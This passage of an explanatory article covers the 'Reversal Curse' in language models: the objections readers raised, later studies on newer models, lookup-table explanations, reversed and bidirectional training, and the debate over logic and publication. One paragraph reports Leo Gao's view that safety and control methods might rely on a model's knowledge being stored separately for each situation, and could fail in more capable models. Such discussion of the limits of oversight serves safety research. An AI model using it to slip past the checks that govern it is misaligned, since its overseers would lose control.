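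One of these readers argued more subtly that if a model reads "A is B" many times and never "B is A", the absence is evidence that people don't say "B is A". Evans answered a similar objection by saying that a model unsure whether a sentence can be reversed should still raise the probability of the reversed version somewhat, and the team found no increase. The dataset strengthens his answer, because 30 of the 60 facts that the models read with the name first also appeared with the description first. A model that had learned this pattern should have given the right name a much higher probability than a random name.

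The most direct challenge came from a blog post that reported a successful reversal. Nobody in the LessWrong discussion names it, but it was probably *Is the Reversal Curse Real?* (2023), which appeared on Andrew Mayne's website that November. According to Daniel Paleka's summary of the disputed post, its author finetuned GPT-3.5 on whole sentences, instead of splitting each into a prompt and a completion and training only on the completion. The model then sometimes produced the name from the description, at least when the name was "Tom Cruise" and the description was invented. As Paleka understood it, the method didn't work for Uriah Hawthorne.

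One of the paper's authors replied that Berglund and colleagues had also trained on the whole sentence, so that couldn't explain the different result. An appendix to the paper confirms that they trained this way. The author suspected that training on a single name had just made the model say "Tom Cruise" more often, whatever the question. This is plausible and easy to test by asking the model about an unrelated description. Without that comparison, the blog post's result doesn't show that the model connected the description with the name.

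Paleka added that researchers can't be sure what OpenAI's finetuning service does or whether it will change. This is a fair concern about the GPT-3 results, but the team ran the LLaMA-1 experiments themselves and saw the same failure.

Other readers doubted that finetuning on a few thousand sentences shows much about pretraining. One argued that finetuning has to overcome a model's existing tendency to treat Daphne Barrington as nobody, and predicted that order would matter less, or not at all, if a strong model learned the facts in pretraining. Evans expected no difference, and two independent studies from 2023 support him. According to Berglund and colleagues, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained language models from scratch on artificial data and found a complete failure to generalise in reverse. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic studied pretrained models of up to 52 billion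 parameters using influence functions, which estimate how much a training example changes the probability of an output. Examples with A before B had far more influence on whether a model continued A with B than examples with B before A, which seemed only to make B more likely in general. The same was true of English-to-Mandarin translation. Grosse's method relies on a series of approximations and the models are private, but the study covers realistic pretraining, unlike Experiment 1.

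Allen-Zhu and Li's work also bears on whether the mixed-order subset in Experiment 1 was too small to help. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) credits them and Berglund's team with discovering the effect at about the same time. According to its summary of their joint finding, showing a model some facts in both orders, in finetuning or in pretraining, doesn't help it reverse the others.

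### Newer models

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact was that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. If the article mentions Oasis first, asking where Oasis played their first gig is a direct question, and asking which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk is a reverse one. Each fact had two direct and two reverse questions, and a model counted as knowing the fact only if it answered all four correctly more often than not.

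Reverse questions were still harder than direct ones, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall only 25% to 33% of the facts without written reasoning, so they passed both reverse questions for roughly two thirds of the facts or more. Like Experiment 2, this is a test of existing knowledge. Much of what is on Wikipedia also appears elsewhere in other orders, so a correct answer doesn't show that a model can reverse something it has read in only one order.

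Calderon and colleagues also found that the models had no more trouble with reverse questions than with direct ones when they could choose from a list of answers. They conclude that the models have stored the fact but can't always recall it. This is compatible with the 2023 results, because a list puts "Oasis" in the prompt, and the model can then check in the familiar direction whether Oasis played at the Boardwalk. Letting the models reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly, with some of the largest gains on reverse questions. The models may be doing on their own what the reader's prompt made GPT-4 do with celebrities and their mothers.

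Researchers continue to treat the Reversal Curse as a real limitation of autoregressive models. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) used four sets of reversal tests to compare training methods that reduce it. The methods worked only when training explicitly required the model to predict the name as well as the description.

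## Why models fail to reverse facts, and whether it matters

Training an autoregressive model on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" makes it more likely to produce the film's title after her name. The training never requires the model to produce her name after the title, so it doesn't reward improvement at that.

Bayes' rule might seem to force the improvement anyway. With n for the name and d for the description, it states:

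P(n | d) = P(d | n) · P(n) / P(d)

If P(d | n) rises and the other terms on the right stay the same, P(n | d) has to rise too. But this leaves out word order. What the model learns is how likely d is to come second when n has come first, and for that quantity the rule reads:

P(n first | d second) = P(d second | n first) · P(n first) / P(d second)

The left side is now the probability that a sentence ending in the description began with the name. The reversal test measures P(n second | d first), the probability that a sentence beginning with the description continues with the name. These probabilities concern different strings, and Bayes' rule doesn't connect them. If every training sentence about Barrington starts with her name, a model can predict all of them perfectly and still give her name any probability, however low, after "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is".

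The model does use the same weights for both strings, so training on one could improve the other as a side effect. For a small training step of size η on "A is B", the effect on the reverse is roughly

Δ log P(A | B) ≈ η · ∇log P(A | B) · ∇log P(B | A)

Each ∇ term is a gradient, the direction in which to change the weights to raise that probability fastest. If the two gradients overlap, learning the fact in one order helps the model produce it in the other. The 2023 results suggest that they hardly overlap, or at least overlap no more for the right name than for a random one.

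Berglund and colleagues briefly sketch a possible explanation. When a model is trained on "A is B", the update may slightly change its internal representation of A to include information about B. It would make sense to change the representation of B as well, but the update depends on how well the model currently predicts B from A, not on whether it will later have to predict A from B. They add that this doesn't rule out a model that has learned to store facts symmetrically, though their experiments found no sign of one.

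### A one-way lookup table

Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, gave a more concrete explanation on Twitter, which a reader copied into the LessWrong discussion of the post by Berglund, Tong and colleagues. He said that a model stores a fact as an entry in a lookup table that maps input A to output B, and that mapping B to A would take a separate entry.

His example is Tom Cruise's mother. The model processes "Tom" and "Cruise" as separate word-pieces, but the lookup has to happen at a single position. Attention heads move information between positions, and an early one first records at the position of "Cruise" that the previous piece was "Tom". A neuron there becomes active only when the current piece is "Cruise" and the previous one is "Tom". It then writes three signals, one to output "Mary", one to output "Lee" next, and one to output "Pfeiffer" after that.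 The first goes more or less directly to the model's output, and later attention heads move the other two to the positions where they are used.

To answer the reverse question, the model would need a neuron that detects "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and outputs "Tom Cruise", and the first neuron doesn't help build it. Nanda couldn't see a reasonable way for a network to implement the symmetry. Another reader, Charbel-Raphaël, suggested a method he admitted was unreasonable, which gives two equivalent things opposite vectors and treats "is" as multiplication by −1. This fails with three equivalent things, because if the first and third vectors are both the opposite of the second, they are identical to each other instead of opposite.

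Nanda's walk-through gives an intuition for how such a circuit could work but does not measure one. Berglund and colleagues cite what they call circumstantial evidence supporting the same explanation. Kevin Meng's team developed a method for editing a single fact inside a model, which changed the fact in one direction only. Mor Geva's team describes facts as directed pairs of keys and values in a model's feed-forward layers.

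The lookup table also makes it less puzzling that the same group had found models answering in German after training on descriptions of the chatbot Pangolin. The tests gave the model a chatbot's name and checked for the behaviour that went with it, and many of the training texts also went from name to behaviour. When one commenter didn't see how to reconcile this result with the reversal failures, Evans replied that he had no full explanation either. The lookup table doesn't explain how a model gets from retrieving "answers in German" to writing German.

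A blog post, *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* (2023), argues that a model can load only a limited amount of knowledge into its working state, so training favours facts that often help prediction. Training therefore attaches many facts to "Tom Cruise", which appears very often, but few to "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", which hardly ever appears. This may well explain part of GPT-4's trouble with celebrities' parents. It doesn't explain the failures on invented celebrities, because the models saw each description exactly as often as the name that went with it.

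### Training in both directions

If models fail to reverse facts because they only predict forwards, an obvious remedy is to train them to predict backwards too. The writer gwern asked why the team hadn't tried reversing the text during pretraining. Predicting the previous word is as valid a training task as predicting the next one, and gwern guessed that reversing a random half of the texts would have little downside.

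Later work mostly bore this out. In the discussion under the post by Berglund, Tong and colleagues, gwern later listed papers from 2023 and 2024 and summarised them as showing much less of a Reversal Curse when an ordinary model also trains on reversed text or when a model is bidirectional. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, one of the papers on reversed text, describes a method that can keep chosen phrases such as names intact, so that "Daphne Barrington" does not become "Barrington Daphne". The paper also reports that models trained this way did better on ordinary tasks than models trained on the same texts in the usual order alone. gwern found this only mildly surprising, since each further example of predicting the next word teaches a model less.

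Bidirectional models such as BERT, an early language model from Google, learn by filling in hidden words from the words on both sides. From "A is B" they have to fill in both "___ is B" and "A is ___", so a single sentence trains them to recall A from B as well as B from A. Masked diffusion models, a newer kind of text generator, also learn to fill in hidden words, and the 2026 theoretical analysis mentioned earlier tries to explain why they suffer less from the problem. Both kinds of model still have to generalise somewhat, because filling the gap in "___ is B" is not quite the same task as completing "B is ___", where the name comes last.

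One reader expected training on reversed text to work but thought it didn't address the interesting question, which was why reading "A is B" isn't enough for a model to learn "B is A". Reversing the text amounts to adding "B is A" to the training data, and a model that reads "B is A" naturally learns it. One author agreed, and thought backward training would probably help. The team had been looking for a setup in which a model infers the reverse without ever seeing it, rather than a practical workaround.

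gwern thought this objection relied on a hidden assumption. To call reversed training a cheat, one has to believe that human brains manage without anything like it, and nobody knows that. A brain could be predicting its recent experience in every direction at once. If so, the result shows only that bidirectional training is better than one-way training, and a small change to how developers prepare their data would deal with it.

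The two sides are answering different questions. If the goal is a model that can reverse facts, gwern is right, and it would be a mistake to rely on the Reversal Curse as a lasting limit on what AI systems can know. But the group asked what a model infers from its training data by itself, and the repairs don't change the answer to that question, because they change the data or the task. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that such methods work only when training explicitly requires the model to predict the name, which supports this reading.

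At least one paper claims to have met the stricter standard. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, published at ICLR 2026, traces the failure to binding, a long-standing problem in cognitive science about how a mind combines separate pieces of information into one concept. It attributes the failure to two weaknesses in transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. The first is inconsistency. The model doesn't represent a concept the same way each time, so what it learns from reading about Barrington may not carry over when it has to produce the name. The second is entanglement, which means that the representations of different concepts interfere with each other.

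Based on this diagnosis, the researchers built a model that learns to predict internal representations instead of words, a design called JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture). They say it is the first to break the Reversal Curse without specially augmented data or bidirectional training, and that memory layers designed to keep concepts apart improve it further. If this result holds for models trained on ordinary text, the short-sighted update is only part of the explanation, because a model with better representations would generalise from one direction to the other even though training did not reward it for doing so.

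### A failure of logic?

Berglund and colleagues called the result "a basic failure of logical deduction" in their 2023 abstract. In the 2024 version, they dropped the phrase from the abstract but kept the idea in the introduction, where they argue that "A is B" states an identity and identity is symmetric. A traditional knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as links between things, preserves this symmetry automatically.

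The authors answered the objection that "is" statements often can't be reversed by pointing out that the reversed statement doesn't even become more probable. The same objection came up on Language Log, a linguistics blog, where one commenter defended the models' behaviour as proper caution and cited Bill Clinton on what the meaning of "is" is. Thomas Shaw replied that always reversing would be just as bad as never reversing. A system that reasons should be able to tell which statements can be reversed.

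On LessWrong, a reader called Dweomite made a better version of the objection. People do reverse the sentence about Uriah Hawthorne and "Abyssal Melodies", but probably not by applying a general rule to "A is B". Such a rule would fail on "mighty is the king of the elves", because "mighty" doesn't answer the question of who the king is. People know what composers are and what names look like, and they may have thousands of such specific patterns. A model that fails to reverse the sentence would then lack knowledge about composers rather than logical ability.

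The models reverse the same sentences almost perfectly when given them in a prompt, which makes this argument unconvincing. They must already have the knowledge of composers and the logic that the step requires, but they don't apply them to a fact while they are learning it. "Failure of logical deduction" is therefore misleading if it suggests that the models can't make the deduction. The paper's introduction itself says that a lack of understanding of logic isn't the explanation.

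The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew the broader conclusion that AI needs new ideas, perhaps neurosymbolic ones, which combine neural networks with explicit rules. He described language models as pointillistic, since their answers depend on exactly how one asks and on what happened to be in the training set. He called the result elegant but thought the problem had a longer history than the paper's first version acknowledged. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he had argued that neural networks without explicit variables and operations on them can't extend a universal relationship beyond their training examples. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had argued that thought is systematic: a mind that can understand a in relation to b can also understand b in relation to a. The Language Log post also took the paper as one of the clearest recent arguments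 for the neurosymbolic approach.

Marcus is right that the failure comes from learning examples without the relation behind them. His diagnosis fits less well with the fact that models can reverse "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" when it appears in the prompt, and can do the same with names they have never seen. This looks very much like an operation on variables. Marcus dismissed it as template matching, but a system that can apply the template to any pair of names has more of the ability he says is missing than he allows.

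Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, said the result doesn't rule out machine learning leading to human-level AI, or show that such AI is far off. He was interested in what it suggests about how models represent the world. He borrowed a term from databases, denormalisation, which means storing a separate copy of the same information wherever it is needed. For example, a company might keep a family's address in each member's record instead of once in a shared table. If models store information this way, researchers might believe they have found a model's representation of truth when the model has one circuit for "this text makes an incorrect claim" and another for "this text has the wrong answer selected".

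Gao thought this mattered in practice for safety work, because some method for controlling a model might work only while the model's knowledge is scattered in this way. For example, a trained system that stores its facts separately for each situation can probably be made to behave incoherently in a few chosen situations without much difficulty. A more capable future model might be able to state that B is A as soon as it has been trained on "A is B", and the method would stop working. Evans agreed that researchers shouldn't assume models have human-like representations just because they respond in human-like ways to many prompts.

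### Does the failure cost anything?

gwern's main objection was to the paper's standard. If a system departs from some ideal but does no worse at anything that matters, the fault may lie with the ideal. gwern called this "the Approximator's Counter". Systems built on formal logic have done far worse than language models at coping with the real world, so falling short of logic is not obviously a defect. "A is B" and "B is A" also often suggest different things to a listener, and a model that stored them identically would lose information. gwern looked up the last ten of his own tweets that used the "A is B" construction and thought that each used "is" in a different sense.

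On this view, models don't learn who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is because hardly anyone asks. If people began to ask, the answer would turn up in the training data and models would learn it. Two-way storage would be harder to build into a network, and it would be right only for some relations, since "A mothered B" doesn't mean that B mothered A. gwern did take seriously the reply that rare reversed questions might start to limit progress once models have mastered the common ones. Training models of different sizes on reversed data would show whether this happens.

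One of the authors answered that a model should learn something about the reverse direction even when a relation is irreversible. After reading "A mothered B", it should assign more probability to "B knows A" and "B likes A", and so connect B with A at least a little. Evans conceded that facts people care about tend to appear in both orders, and that benchmarks mostly test such facts. But a model meant to do original scientific work would need important facts that its training data covers poorly because they are new, underrated or misunderstood. He also wanted "logic" to include inference from scattered evidence, such as concluding that a coin is biased from flips reported across many documents. *Connecting the Dots* later found that models can do some inference of this kind.

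Evans is more convincing about new discoveries, because a result that only one paper reports may well appear in only one order. The problem disappears if the model looks the paper up, since the fact is then in the prompt. For well-known facts, gwern was closer to the truth, though "no cost" was too strong. One reader asked ChatGPT what work Ed Witten won his 1990 Fields Medal for, and it replied that he had never won one. When asked who won the medal in 1990, it included Witten. Calderon and colleagues found such failures in much newer models too.

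### Do people have it too?

People are slower to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards, and Berglund and colleagues cite several psychological studies in which backward recall was harder. In one, Li and Lewandowsky (1995) found that changing the visual and spatial features of the study material affected backward recall but not forward recall, which suggests that the two rely on different processes. Research on other primates indicates that they often fail to transfer what they have learned in one temporal order to the reverse order. But most of these studies tested memory for sequences rather than facts, and the team knew of no effect in humans as stark as a complete failure to generalise.

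The blog post on lookup compares the problem to matching names and faces. Its author can often picture a face from a name but struggles to recall a name from a face. On LessWrong, jefftk predicted that people would also do worse at naming Pfeiffer's son than Cruise's mother, because they remember the fact as one about the celebrity. Caspar Oesterheld predicted the opposite, because many people would recognise Pfeiffer's name but couldn't produce it, just as more people might be able to say who was born in Ulm than where Einstein was born. He thought a fair test needs two items that are equally familiar on their own.

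Evans guessed that people also learn in one direction, and learn the other by rehearsing, though he called this highly speculative. Someone learning Spanish repeats "casa, house, casa, house" and so practises both orders. If he is right, people differ from models less in how they store a fact than in what they do when they first meet it, and reversed training would be a crude substitute for rehearsal. Marcus thought the comparison with people was irrelevant, since nobody would accept a calculator that was slower and less accurate on awkward numbers just because people are.

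### Whether to publish

A reader called Sune worried that the research could advance AI capabilities a lot and safety much less, and asked why the team had done and published it. A co-author replied that understanding how models differ from people was worth the risk, and that the risk was small. The co-author argued that the problem couldn't be holding models back much, since nobody had noticed it before, and that many facts appear in both orders anyway. The co-author added that if fixing it brought large gains, developers could already have switched to bidirectional models.

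Before publishing, the team checked whether releasing the findings could do harm, and the paper credits Balesni and Evans with contributing to this information hazard review. Sune's worry had some basis, since papers on fixing the Reversal Curse began to appear before the end of 2023, and at least one claimed better performance on ordinary tasks too. But those papers used reversed text and bidirectional prediction, which gwern and the authors had already named in the discussion, and bidirectional models existed before the paper.
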